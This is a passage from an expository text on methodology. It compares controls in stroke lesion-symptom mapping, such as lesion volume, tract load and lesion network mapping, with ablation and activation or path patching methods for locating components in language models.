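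At the two later stages, a few random sets did far more harm than the rest because they included neurons that the whole network depends on. The spread of the results kept growing as Wilam drew more sets, so the number of standard deviations a concept lay above the average was not a useful measure. Such harmful sets are easy to miss in a small sample. If one neuron is essential, a random 5% of the network has a 1 in 20 chance of including it. About 16 of 320 sets will contain it, but with only 20 sets there is a 36% chance that none will.

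Exceeding every random set is therefore a demanding test, and a concept can fail it even if its carriers matter. The number of sets also limits how small p can be. With 320 sets, the minimum is 1/321, or about 0.003115. Wilam used Holm's method to correct for testing 16 concepts, which requires the smallest p to be at most 0.05/16, or 0.003125. No concept could have passed with 200 sets, but 320 were just enough, and the 2, 8 and 8 concepts all passed.

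The main weakness is that the random sets matched the carriers only in number. When Wilam measured each neuron's ordinary activity without regard to its position in the code, the median effect at the last stage rose from 0.40 to 0.73 nats. Wilam's explanation is that this looser method also selects neurons that are very active only because of where they are read, and removing very active neurons does more harm. Some of the original 0.40 may have the same cause. The carriers of `for` were also concentrated among neurons that carry many other concepts. Carriers of other concepts would be a stricter control, because they are also active neurons that the model uses for Python.

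### Removing up to 512 heads from a reasoning model

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used controls matched by layer. They studied a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In it they identified "receiver heads", which focus their attention on a few earlier sentences of that reasoning. These heads are more common in late layers, so a purely random control would have removed heads at different depths. For every k receiver heads they removed from a layer, the control removed k other heads from the same layer.

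The model attempted 32 mathematics problems 16 times each under every condition. The intact model got 64.1% right.

| Heads removed (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | No significant change | No significant change |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference at 512 heads was significant in a paired test across the problems (p = 0.02). It remained when Bogdan and colleagues excluded attempts that ran out of space before reaching an answer. Removing the control heads still caused a drop of 26.8 percentage points, nearly three quarters of the 36.4-point drop from removing the receiver heads. Most of the damage therefore did not depend on removing receiver heads in particular. The evidence for a difference is also modest, because a simple correction for trying three numbers of heads raises the p-value to 0.06.

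The control was also less reliable at 512 heads. In some late layers, more than half of the heads counted as receiver heads, so too few others remained to match them. Bogdan and colleagues instead used the heads with the least focused attention in those layers, so some heads were in both sets. This overlap should make the two results more alike. But choosing the least focused heads could exaggerate the difference if those heads also add little to the residual stream, and the control did not match heads on norm.

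The number of heads removed affects what such a comparison can show. In the grammar study described earlier, the choice of units mattered most when the experiment removed only 0.5% of them, whereas here a difference became significant only after more than a quarter of the heads were removed. It makes sense to test several sizes and report the results for all of them.

### When matching on performance is a mistake

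Matching controls to the target on performance loss can remove the effect under study. If a researcher keeps only the control sets that lower the copying score as much as the target does, the comparison can't show that the target has a larger effect on copying.

The same problem arises in a milder form when the measure of overall performance includes the task. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so removing a true copying head also raises the loss on ordinary text. Suppose removing it raises the loss by 0.5 nats on words the network has to copy and has no effect on other words. If a tenth of the words are copies, the average loss rises by 0.05 nats. A control ablation that raises the average loss equally, but spreads the increase evenly over all words, raises the loss on copied words by 0.05 nats, so removing the head still looks ten times as harmful to copying. If half the words are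 copies, the matched control raises the loss on them by 0.25 nats, and removing the head looks only twice as harmful. If every word is a copy, the two ablations look equally harmful.

Regressing lesion volume out of patients' scores is a similar mistake. Researchers can avoid it in a network by comparing ablations that do equal harm on text or tasks that do not need the ability. If ablating the target then harms the task more than ablating other components does, it is fair to claim that the target matters more for the task.

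Matching on performance also selects unusual controls. If removing the target does a lot of harm, a random set with the same number of components will do as much only if it happens to include essential ones. Otherwise the control has to be larger. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that removing a few "keystone" neurons makes a language model collapse, and measures how many random neurons must be removed to cause a comparable collapse. That number is a good measure of the keystone neurons' importance, but the comparison does not control for size. The study controls for size with other comparisons, including random neurons from the same kinds of modules and neurons with large weights, and none of these caused the same collapse.

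### Removing components at random

Network researchers have another option that stroke research lacks, which is to assign the damage at random. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version component attribution via regression, or COAR. They remove a random subset of a network's components, record the output, and repeat this many thousands of times. Then they fit a regression, which in the notation used for patients is

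Y = b + w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_N D_N,

where Y is the loss, and Dᵢ is 1 if component i was missing and 0 if it was present. The weight wᵢ estimates how much harm comes from removing component i.

Random removal breaks the correlation between damage in different places. In the example of areas A and B, damage to B falsely appeared to lower scores by 12 points because most strokes damaged both areas or neither. If a separate coin toss decided whether to remove each area, damage to A would be equally common with and without damage to B, and the false effect would disappear, except for chance variation.

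It also breaks the link between location and size. Shah and colleagues remove the same number of components every time, so no component can be more common in large ablations than in small ones. Fixing the number creates a slight negative correlation between the removal of any two components, equal to −1/(N − 1). With two areas the correlation is −1, which is why comparing patients with lesions of equal volume made damage to B look beneficial. With the 2,306 components of their smallest network, it is about −0.0004. A drawback of fixing the number is that the data determine only how the weights differ from one another, since adding the same amount to all of them can be offset by changing b. Tossing a coin for each component avoids this.

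Shah and colleagues mainly tested image classifiers. In one with 22,720 components, they removed a random 5% 100,000 times. For each image, they then predicted the effect of removing new random subsets. Their predictions correlated with the true results at 0.65 on average, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of removing components one at a time. Single ablations do worse partly because they test each component only while all the others are intact.

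Random removal does not show whether a component's effect is specific to one task. A head like Q, for example, would have a large weight on copying and on everything else. Shah and colleagues therefore compare each component's weights on target examples with its weights on other examples. Removing eight components chosen this way cut the classifier's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while its overall accuracy held steady.

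The regression is also linear, so it assumes that the effect of removing several components is the sum of their separate effects. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, and interactions between components are one likely reason. Suppose that either of two heads can do a job, so the loss is 20 when both are missing and 0 otherwise. Removing one head at a time doesn't change the loss. If a coin toss decides whether to remove each head, the regression gives each a weight of 10. It then predicts a loss of 5 when one head is missing and 15 when both are. If the experiment removes each head only 10% of the time, the weights fall to 2 and the predicted loss without both heads is 3.8. A component's weight therefore depends on how much of the rest of the network the experiment removes.

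Adding the product D₁D₂ to the regression would solve the problem for these two heads, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) search for the important combinations instead. They fit a series of small decision trees to the results of random ablations, then extract the strongest interactions from the trees. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered history questions, ablating heads from three neighbouring layers at a time. When they used the results to decide which heads to keep, the reduced networks were more accurate than those chosen by a linear fit or by picking the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers.

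Decision trees may miss an interaction between components that show no effect in smaller combinations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for backup heads more directly, by removing the main heads first and then checking which other heads have become more important.

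## Controlling for damage to white-matter tracts in patients

Lesion volume does not show whether the lost tissue processed language or only carried signals between other areas. Disconnecting two areas can impair a task that needs both, even if both survive, as the neuroimaging researcher Grigori Yourganov notes in MUSC Health's *Predicting language deficits after stroke with connectome-based imaging* (2016). Researchers therefore have to account for damage to nearby tracts before attributing a deficit to a cortical area.

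Voxel-by-voxel maps are poor at detecting a severed tract, because a stroke can cut it anywhere along its length. Two patients may lose the same connection without sharing a damaged voxel. Each stretch of the tract then looks less important than it is, just as damage to each of the five parts of area A appeared to lower the score by 11.1 points when it actually lowered it by 20.

Strokes deep in the brain are a useful test case because they can cause aphasia while sparing the cortex. Besides disconnection, *Uncinate fasciculus and its cortical terminals in aphasia after subcortical stroke* mentions two possible explanations, that a deep stroke may disturb the cortex's blood supply or that deep grey matter may take part in language itself. In that study, patients with more damage to the left uncinate fasciculus, which joins the frontal and temporal lobes, had worse language. This fits disconnection,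 but poor blood flow could accompany the same damage. In *The contribution of white matter pathology, hypoperfusion, lesion load, and stroke recurrence*, Sharif, Goldberg and colleagues (2022) set out to separate these influences, whose independent contributions were still unclear.

### Measuring damage to a tract

If an atlas assigns 12,000 voxels to a tract and the lesion covers 3,000 of them, the tract load is 3,000/12,000, or 0.25.

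Tracts run in slightly different places in different people. Many atlases therefore combine scans of several healthy people and record, for each voxel, the share p of them in whom the tract passes through it. The probability-weighted load is

L = Σ pD / Σ p,

where D is 1 if the voxel is damaged and 0 if it is intact. Suppose the tract passes through 6,000 of the 12,000 voxels in everyone and through the other 6,000 in only a quarter of people. The weights then add up to 7,500. A lesion that destroys 3,000 voxels of the core has a weighted load of 0.40, while one that destroys 3,000 voxels at the margin has a weighted load of 0.10.

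Load also doesn't account for the direction of the fibres. A tract modelled as a cable 100 mm long with a cross-section of 120 square millimetres contains 12,000 voxels of 1 cubic millimetre. A lesion that destroys the full cross-section along 5 mm of the cable covers 600 voxels, a load of only 0.05, but cuts every fibre. A lesion that destroys a quarter of the cross-section along the whole cable has a load of 0.25 but cuts only a quarter of the fibres.

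*Metric comparison of connectome-based lesion-symptom mapping in post-stroke aphasia* (Ding, Thye and colleagues, 2024) describes two alternatives. One is to estimate disconnection by overlaying the lesion on an atlas of streamlines, which are computed paths that represent bundles of fibres, and calculating the share that pass through the lesion. Researchers can do this for a named tract or for the connections between each pair of brain regions. In the cable example, the slice would score 100%.

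The other alternative is diffusion imaging, which measures how water moves through the patient's own brain. Water moves more easily along fibres than across them, so software can trace the surviving tracts and estimate their condition. This avoids relying on other people's anatomy, but the tracing can fail. In a study of 50 patients, Ding and colleagues could not reconstruct the arcuate fasciculus in 7, or the inferior fronto-occipital fasciculus, which runs from the frontal lobe to the back of the brain, in 24. Most of these failures seemed to come from complete disconnection, so excluding these patients removes many of those with the worst damage from the analysis.

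### The arcuate fasciculus and fluent speech

The arcuate fasciculus links the temporal and frontal lobes, both directly and through the parietal lobe. Wang, Marchina and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting speech fluency and naming abilities in aphasic patients*, measured damage to it in 50 people at least six months after a stroke, all of whom had had some degree of non-fluent aphasia. They mapped the tract from diffusion scans of 12 healthy adults and weighted each voxel by the share of those adults whose arcuate passed through it. They reported lesion load in millilitres, without dividing it by the tract's size.

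Wang and colleagues recorded the patients in conversation and counted their words per minute. They also counted how many of the words were intelligible, accurate, relevant and informative, and asked the patients to name 15 pictures. For comparison, they calculated a grey-matter load from the areas that were active when other healthy adults repeated short phrases. The table shows how much of the variance each load explained.

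| Score | Arcuate load | Grey-matter load | Both maps added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative words per minute | 66% | 58% | 59% |
| All words per minute | 53% | 43% | 45% |
| Picture naming | 49% | 44% | 42% |

In a separate comparison of tracts, arcuate load explained 63% of the variance in informative words, compared with 33% for the extreme capsule and 28% for the uncinate fasciculus. In a model that included all three loads and lesion volume, only arcuate load was a significant predictor.

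Two of the patients show that a smaller lesion can have a larger arcuate load. A 37-year-old woman had a lesion of 184 ml but an arcuate load of only 1.5 ml, and spoke 77 words per minute. A 62-year-old man had a lesion of only 71 ml but an arcuate load of 7.1 ml, and spoke 2.3 words per minute. Such patients are exceptions, since arcuate load and lesion volume have a correlation of 0.76 across the published data for all 50 patients.

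Wang and colleagues suggest an arcuate load of about 4 ml as the threshold for severe impairment. For informative speech, a cutoff of 3.75 ml identified 91% of the severely impaired patients and correctly classified 85% of the others. The best cutoff for lesion volume, 105 ml, identified 80% of the severely impaired patients and correctly classified 85% of the others. They also report an accuracy of 96% for arcuate load and 88% for volume, but this is the probability that a severely impaired patient has a higher value than a less impaired one, not the share of patients classified correctly. They chose and tested the cutoffs on the same patients, and 30 of the 50 came from the earlier study that had linked arcuate load to fluency. They accept that the threshold needs replication.

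It is harder to conclude that the tract matters more than the cortex. The grey-matter map covered every area that was active during phrase repetition, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it included areas speech does not depend on. When two kinds of damage overlap, the one measured more precisely tends to appear the stronger predictor in a regression. Wang and colleagues also caution against treating a structure as the source of a function just because damage to it predicts a deficit.

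### Where several tracts converge

In some places, called bottlenecks, several tracts run so close together that a small lesion can cut them all. Griffis, Nenert and colleagues (2017) studied two of them in *Damage to white matter bottlenecks contributes to language impairments*. The posterior one lies under the temporal lobe, where the arcuate meets the inferior longitudinal and inferior fronto-occipital fasciculi, two tracts that help link sounds to meaning. The anterior one lies deep in the frontal lobe, where the uncinate and inferior fronto-occipital fasciculi meet fibres from the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. On their atlas, the overlapping parts took up only about 0.4 and 0.5 ml.

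Damage at a white-matter bottleneck can cause several deficits at once, so a lesion map may make the bottleneck look like an area with a general role in language. Griffis and colleagues tested 43 people at least a year after a left-hemisphere stroke. The patients listed words from a category or beginning with a given letter, named pictures, and decided whether animals were both native to the United States and commonly used by humans. After controlling for lesion volume, damage to the posterior bottleneck predicted worse scores on all three tests, while damage to the anterior bottleneck predicted worse scores only on word listing.

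Next, Griffis and colleagues asked whether damage to the whole tracts or the nearby cortex could explain these results. They first predicted each score from the lesion loads on the relevant tracts and cortical areas, then added whether the lesion touched the bottleneck as a predictor.

| Test | Variance explained by tract and cortical loads | After adding bottleneck damage |
|---|---|---|
| Listing words | 64% | 84% |
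| Naming pictures | 49% | 72% |
| Judging animals | 34% | 50% |

The model for listing words had 17 predictors for 43 patients, which makes a close fit easy to achieve. But adding the bottlenecks still raises the figure from 46% to 73% after the standard adjustment for the number of predictors.

The location of the damage therefore seems to matter as well as the load, though not necessarily because several tracts converge there. Griffis and colleagues acknowledge that a bottleneck may instead contain a vital part of one or two tracts. As the cable example shows, a small lesion in the right place can cut far more fibres than its load suggests. Only four patients had damage to the posterior bottleneck alone, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the anterior one. Griffis and colleagues also cite a case that supports disconnection more directly, in which a patient with damage confined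 to the posterior white matter had severe difficulty producing speech, although the frontal lobe was intact.

### Seven tracts and the recovery of speech

In *Anterior connectivity critical for recovery of connected speech after stroke*, Ding and Schnur (2022) used a longer series of controls. They followed 40 people from the first days after a left-hemisphere stroke and enrolled them whether or not they had aphasia. The sample therefore included more small lesions, which are more likely to damage one tract and spare its neighbours.

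About four days after the stroke, and again at up to three follow-ups over the next year, the participants looked through a picture book of *Cinderella* and told the story in their own words. Ding and Schnur scored fluency (words per minute), structural complexity, grammatical accuracy and the use of nouns compared with other words. They defined recovery as the later score minus the first one. The analysis then went as follows:

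1. Remove the part of each recovery score that the patient's first score and lesion volume predict.
2. For each of seven tracts, compare the recovery of patients whose lesions overlap it by more than 100 cubic millimetres with that of the others. The tracts were the three segments of the arcuate, the uncinate, the frontal aslant tract, and the inferior longitudinal and fronto-occipital fasciculi.
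3. Accept a difference only if p is below 0.05/7, or about 0.0071.
4. Repeat the successful comparisons while controlling for damage to the grey matter at both ends of the tract.
5. Repeat the main analysis in the 20 patients who attended every session.

The first step matters because patients who start with worse speech have more room to improve. Without it, damage that causes a severe initial deficit could appear to help recovery.

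Only the frontal aslant tract passed the third step. It joins part of Broca's area to regions higher in the frontal lobe that help plan movement. The table gives the p-values.

| Score and time after stroke | All available patients | With grey-matter control | Patients at every session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, 2 months | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.19 |
| Structural complexity, 6 months | Below 0.007 | 0.02 | Below 0.03 |
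| Structural complexity, 12 months | Below 0.007 | 0.01 | Below 0.03 |

Ding and Schnur report that all three results remained significant after the grey-matter control. They did at the usual 0.05 level, but the two results for complexity no longer met the threshold from the third step. A looser threshold is reasonable for rechecking one tract that has already passed. However, seven tracts, four scores and three follow-ups make 84 comparisons, and they corrected for only seven at a time. If the comparisons were independent and no tract had any effect, the chance of at least one positive result would still be 45%. Three results for the same tract are less likely to be due to chance, though the two for complexity come largely from the same patients.

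The results also don't justify the paper's conclusion that recovery "requires" this tract. Only 3 of the 25 patients in the 12-month analysis started with impaired sentence complexity, and all 3 returned to the normal range. Damage to the tract was associated with smaller gains, mostly among people whose sentences had never been abnormally simple.

Damage to the arcuate did not predict recovery, but this does not contradict the earlier finding. Wang and colleagues studied how well people with aphasia spoke long after a stroke, whereas Ding and Schnur studied improvement that the first score did not predict. If arcuate damage affects later speech mainly by making the first score worse, Ding and Schnur's adjustment for that score would hide its effect.

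### When tract damage is part of the effect

The hundred patients from earlier show why adjusting for a tract can be right or wrong. Let A now be a tract and B the cortex above it. Cutting A lowers a patient's score by 20 points, and damage to B has no effect of its own. As before, patients with damage to B score 12 points lower on average, and adjusting for A reduces this difference to zero.

Zero is the right answer if the question is whether damage to the cortex at B itself contributes to the deficit. But if lesions start in B and often extend down into the tract, the tract damage is a mediator, and 12 points is the right answer for a clinician who wants to know how such a lesion affects a patient. The data are identical in both cases, so whether to adjust for tract damage has to depend on the question. The same choice arises when ablating a network component that other components' signals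 pass through.

Adjustment also requires patients with damage to one structure but not the other. According to *Neuroplasticity of Language Networks in Aphasia*, most strokes of the middle cerebral artery damage both grey matter and the tracts beneath it. In the data from Wang and colleagues, lesion volume and arcuate load have a correlation of 0.76, so volume accounts for 57% of the variance in arcuate load. A model that controls for volume can estimate the tract's effect only from the remaining 43%. A tract may therefore lose its significance because the data can't separate its effect from that of volume.

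Ding and Schnur's grey-matter control has a similar weakness. If a task needs a tract and the areas at its ends, damage to any of the three will impair performance. An intact tract doesn't help patients who have lost an end area, so evidence for the tract has to come from patients whose end areas survive. Strokes confined to white matter are therefore especially informative, as long as researchers also check blood flow to the cortex.

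### How much depends on the measure

Controlling for tract damage is straightforward only if different measures of it agree. Ding and colleagues compared eight measures in 50 people with long-standing aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke. For each of six tracts, they calculated two of the measures, lesion load and the share of streamlines cut, from the lesion and an atlas. The other six came from diffusion scans and included the volume of the surviving tract and how strongly water moved in one direction. They then tested whether each measure improved predictions of picture naming after controlling for lesion volume and type of scan.

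No tract had consistently significant effects. For five of the six, at least two measures were significant or nearly so, but at least three were not. The sixth, a branch of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, had no significant or nearly significant effects. For the arcuate, only one of load and disconnection was significant. Results for a comprehension test were similarly mixed.

Some of this inconsistency is expected. If a real effect is close to the significance threshold, small differences between measures will put it above the threshold in some analyses and below it in others. Ding and colleagues also did not correct for the number of tests, because they wanted to compare the patterns of results.

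The correlations between measures are a stronger reason for concern because they do not depend on a threshold. For connections between pairs of language regions, estimates from diffusion scans and from atlases had a median correlation of 0.22, below the 0.70 that Ding and colleagues consider the usual minimum for two measures of the same thing. They also compared summaries of the whole network, such as the average strength of its connections. Nine of these 12 correlations were below 0.3, and some were negative.

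The diffusion measures also often disagreed with one another, even though they come from scans of the patient's own brain, and nobody knows the true state of the connections to check them against. When a study reports only one measure of tract damage, readers therefore cannot tell whether another reasonable measure would have changed the result. Ding and colleagues recommend testing a finding in a second group of patients.

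### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Another method looks for areas that a lesion might affect from a distance. Lesion network mapping, introduced in 2015, tries to explain why lesions in different places can cause the same symptom. It does not trace fibres. It uses functional connectivity, the tendency of activity in two places to rise and fall together, and takes this information from healthy people. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, describe the usual procedure:

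1. Take the location of one patient's lesion.
2. In brain scans of about 1,000 healthy people, find the voxels whose activity is significantly correlated with activity at that location.
3. Repeat this for every patient with the symptom.
4. Keep the voxels that are connected to most of the lesion sites, for example at least 75%.

In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that lesion network mapping produces nearly the same map regardless of the symptom. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, van den Heuvel noticed that a published network for psychosis looked like those for addiction and depression, then found the same pattern in studies of migraine, insomnia and vertigo. Lesions placed at random also gave essentially the same map. More than 200 studies have used the method, and at least seven clinical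 trials were relying on its maps. VU Amsterdam, where van den Heuvel works, says the findings raise questions about whether the method can distinguish the networks behind different disorders.

The reason is easier to see in a formula. For n lesions, the value of the map at voxel v is

M(v) = (1/n) Σ C(lᵢ, v),

where C(lᵢ, v) is 1 if the site of lesion i is connected to v in healthy people, and 0 otherwise. The patients contribute only the locations lᵢ. Everything else comes from C, the reference connectome, which is the same in every study. If the lesions are scattered across the brain, M(v) approaches the share of the brain that is connected to v. Highly connected regions, or hubs, will therefore score well for almost any symptom.

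Defenders of the method reply that a proper analysis includes a specificity test, which compares the map with one from lesions that cause other symptoms. Suppose a hub is connected to 90% of the lesions that cause a symptom and 90% of those that don't, while another region is connected to 60% and 20%, respectively. A 75% threshold would keep the hub and miss the other region, but the specificity test would rule out the hub and identify the other region. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* compared 21 cases with 97 lesions that did not cause somatic symptoms, and with networks from random locations.

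Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users of the method, reanalysed their own data and concluded that their maps were specific to each condition. According to *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), they say van den Heuvel's team did not run specificity tests. Van den Heuvel doubts that further testing can solve the problem, because every map still comes from the same connectome. Fox concedes that the method's developers had not published clear instructions for the analysis. František Váša, a neuroscientist who does not use the method, thinks the critique identified a real limitation but did not show that the maps contain no information about particular conditions.

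The formula supports Váša's position. Maps from studies that all use one connectome can still differ if the lesions are in different places, and subtracting a control map removes what they share. But because the connectome is shared, an uncontrolled map is weak evidence about a symptom. Even a specific map may not be useful for prediction. Askham mentions a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict patients' deficits after stroke.

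Cui and colleagues propose a different control. They move each lesion to a random place, keeping its size and shape and the amount of overlap between lesions, and make a new map. After 10,000 repetitions, they keep only the voxels where the real map exceeds what random placement would produce. A hub then has to be connected to more of the lesions than other regions are. With this control, lesions that impair vision mapped to visual areas, and those that cause amnesia mapped to areas that included the hippocampus, which is important for memory. No voxels remained for 100 randomly placed lesions, for 100 lesions from a mixture of conditions, or for migraine. The migraine data included only 11 sites, however, so the analysis could have missed a real network.

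Cui and colleagues also separate related symptoms by removing what the symptoms' maps have in common. They tried this on two groups of patients, one unaware of their paralysis and the other unaware of their blindness. The remaining maps mainly covered movement areas for the first group and visual areas for the second.

None of the ten conditions in their data was aphasia, and randomly placed lesions may be too weak a control for it. Strokes that cause aphasia cluster in the territory of the middle cerebral artery, so a map of these strokes could differ from a random one because of the arteries alone. A stricter comparison would use patients who had strokes in the same territory but did not develop aphasia.

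## Separating a component's own work from signals that pass through it

Ablating a component that mainly passes on information produced by other components can mislead in the same way as a stroke that cuts a tract under healthy cortex.

### What could count as a tract

A shared pathway in a neural network is only analogous to a white-matter tract. Researchers have no agreed way to decide where such a pathway begins and ends, or how much of it an ablation has destroyed.

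In a transformer, the residual stream carries signals past each component rather than through it. Removing an attention head deletes what that head would have added, but everything that earlier components added still reaches the later layers. A stroke lesion in the cortex can also damage the tract beneath it, so in this respect the effects of removing a single head are easier to attribute to the head itself.

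Some ablations cut signals passing between other components. Removing a direction from the residual stream deletes whatever earlier components wrote along it, so no later component can use that information. Skipping a layer leaves the stream in place but stops that layer's transfers between positions. Removing a single head can have a similar effect if the head copies information between positions. According to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), previous-token heads copy information about each token to the next position, and induction heads, which continue repeated phrases, depend on those copies. Removing the previous-token head makes the network worse at repeating phrases even though its induction heads are intact, much as a patient can lose speech when a tract is cut.

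### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let h be a head's normal output and r its replacement. Later components normally produce the outputs m(h), and they produce m(r) once they have responded to the ablation. If L(x, y) is the loss when the head outputs x and the later components output y, then:

- Total effect = L(r, m(r)) − L(h, m(h))
- Direct effect = L(r, m(h)) − L(h, m(h))
- Indirect effect = L(r, m(r)) − L(r, m(h))

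An ordinary ablation measures a head's total effect on the prediction. To measure the direct effect, the researcher freezes all later components at their normal outputs, so the ablation can change the prediction only through what the head itself adds to the final sum. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

A head can do something highly specific whose only use is to guide a later head. Its direct effect may then be close to zero, so dividing its effect into direct and indirect parts does not separate the head's own work from signals that pass through it.

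### Activation patching

Activation patching is a form of resampling in which the researcher picks the other prompt to test a particular question. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates the procedure with a question of fact:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the network on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
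3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris.
5. Repeat for the other components.

A component that only detects that the text is English should have nearly the same output on both prompts, so swapping its output changes little. Patching therefore leaves much of the general-purpose activity that zero ablation would disturb nearly unchanged. But it does not distinguish the component that computes the landmark's location from a head that only carries the landmark's name to the end of the sentence, because the outputs of both differ between the prompts.

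The swap can go in either direction. Noising puts the component's values from the other prompt into a normal run, and tests whether the component is needed for the right answer. Denoising puts the component's normal values into a run on the other prompt, and tests whether those values are enough to restore the right answer.

### Path patching

Path patching changes one connection and holds the others fixed. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced it in a study of GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct completion is "Mary". Attention heads in the last few layers, called Name Movers, copy a name to the output. Slightly earlier heads, called S-Inhibition heads, make the Name Movers attend less to the repeated name.

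To test the connection from an S-Inhibition head to the Name Movers, the researcher does the following:

1. Run the network on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, and save all activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again with the S-Inhibition head's output taken from the other sentence. Freeze every other attention head at its original output, but recompute the feed-forward blocks and normalisation.
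3. Save the queries that the Name Movers would now receive. A query determines which positions a head attends to.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only those queries, and let everything after them respond.
5. Compare the result with the intact run.

Freezing the other heads closes any route that passes through a third head. Four heads, the S-Inhibition heads, had a large effect through their direct connection to the Name Movers, which attended more to the repeated name after the swap. In a related experiment, the S-Inhibition heads' outputs were replaced with their outputs on sentences that repeated the other person's name. The logit of the right name went from 3.55 above that of the wrong name to 3.16 below it. The task depends heavily on these heads, through their effect on other heads.

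Path patching also distinguishes two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B strengthens or weakens that signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They duplicate parts of the network's computation until every path has its own copy of the input, then feed a different text into all the paths that a hypothesis treats as unimportant. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change. They tested this on induction in a small two-layer model, where the simplest account involves a previous-token head, an induction head and the induction head's direct inputs. On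 a scale where 0% means doing no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% means a perfect match, that account scored 28.2%, so much of the effect travelled by routes it omits, even in a network this small. The score rose to 48.6% when they let other first-layer heads pass on information about the tokens involved.

### A working measure of shared-pathway load

Path patching needs a hypothesis about which connections matter. A cruder check is to see how much harm an ablation does to tasks that have nothing to do with the target. For a component c and K unrelated tasks, a workable definition of shared-pathway load is

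load(c) = (1/K) Σ ΔLₖ(c),

where ΔLₖ(c) is the rise in loss on task k when c is missing. This is a proposal and has no established thresholds. Unlike tract load, it measures the consequences of damage instead of its extent.

Some components clearly have a high load. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* identifies "universal heads" in every Llama model it covers and in two Qwen models, usually in the first or second layer. Without these heads, the models often produce repetitive or degenerate text instead of ordinary wrong answers. One such head in Llama-3.1-8B attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani found a similar head among the 17 components shared by all six of their tasks. It paid 7.9 times as much attention to the start marker as to the body of the prompt. When they split pairs of task circuits into shared and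 exclusive parts, removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition.

Their results also show how easily a shared component can be mistaken for a task-specific one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets that their two selection methods chose for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the sets that one of the methods chose for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) similarly reports that searches for the heads behind particular relations repeatedly returned a common core that worked across families of relations.

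Other studies found more separation between tasks. In *K-MSHC* (2025), the strongest heads for each task in Gemma-9B hardly overlapped, even between two kinds of arithmetic problem. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) tested learned features on a small set of tasks. Removing the features for facts about countries mostly left accuracy on other tasks at or near 100%, whereas removing those for verb forms lowered it to as little as 62–73%. The degree to which other tasks depend on a component varies enough to be worth measuring each time.

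The measure depends on which tasks the battery includes, so a component used only for legal questions will have a load of zero if no task involves law. It also can't distinguish a head that carries signals for many tasks from a feed-forward block that does a calculation they all need, and it will miss a pathway that has a backup.

A single number also can't show how a component's role changes between tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes that a head used in several tasks often produces a different output in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, studied this more directly, by analogy with brain regions that take part in many tasks. They gave five models the same facts about links between A, B and C and changed only the question, asking either whether a path ran from A through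 B to C or whether A linked directly to C. They then shifted an early head's output by a fixed amount and measured the effect later in the model. In the smallest model, changing the question more than doubled the head's influence on one later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 in standardised units, but reduced its influence on a later point in the residual stream from 0.0446 to 0.0346.

### A head that costs 0.40 nats

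Suppose a researcher removes one head and obtains these results:

| Measurement | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Target task, total effect | 0.40 |
| Target task, direct effect | 0.10 |
| Target task, indirect effect | 0.30 |
| Each of three unrelated tasks | 0.28 |
| Shared-pathway load | 0.28 |
| Target loss minus load | 0.12 |

The network depends on this head for the target task, at least on these prompts and with this replacement value. Three quarters of the effect runs through later components. Removing the head also harms unrelated tasks 70% as much as the target task, so naming the head after the target task would be misleading.

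The direct effect of 0.10 and the excess of 0.12 are similar only by coincidence. The direct effect may be just as large on the unrelated tasks, in which case the excess on the target task comes from the indirect effect. Measuring the direct effect on all four tasks would show whether this is so.

Even the excess of 0.12 may have nothing to do with the head's function. Suppose removing the head lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 0.68 on every task. The loss then rises by 0.40 nats if the intact network had 50% confidence in the right answer, but by 0.28 nats if it had 67%. The whole excess could therefore come from the target task being slightly harder. The comparison should use unrelated tasks on which the intact network is about as confident in the right answer as it is on the target task.

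The researcher also needs to know how large an excess other heads produce. Huang got similar figures for copying and addition, but the comparison with random heads left it doubtful that the five heads were specific to copying. Without such a comparison, the results in the table support the claim that the head matters for the target task and for others. They don't show that the head is specific to the target or that it only passes signals along, because a head doing useful general-purpose work would give the same numbers.

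Path patching from this head to each later head would show how much of the other 0.30 nats passes through each one. If most of it passes through a few heads that matter only for the target, the case that this head has a specific role becomes much stronger.

### Interactions hidden in patching results

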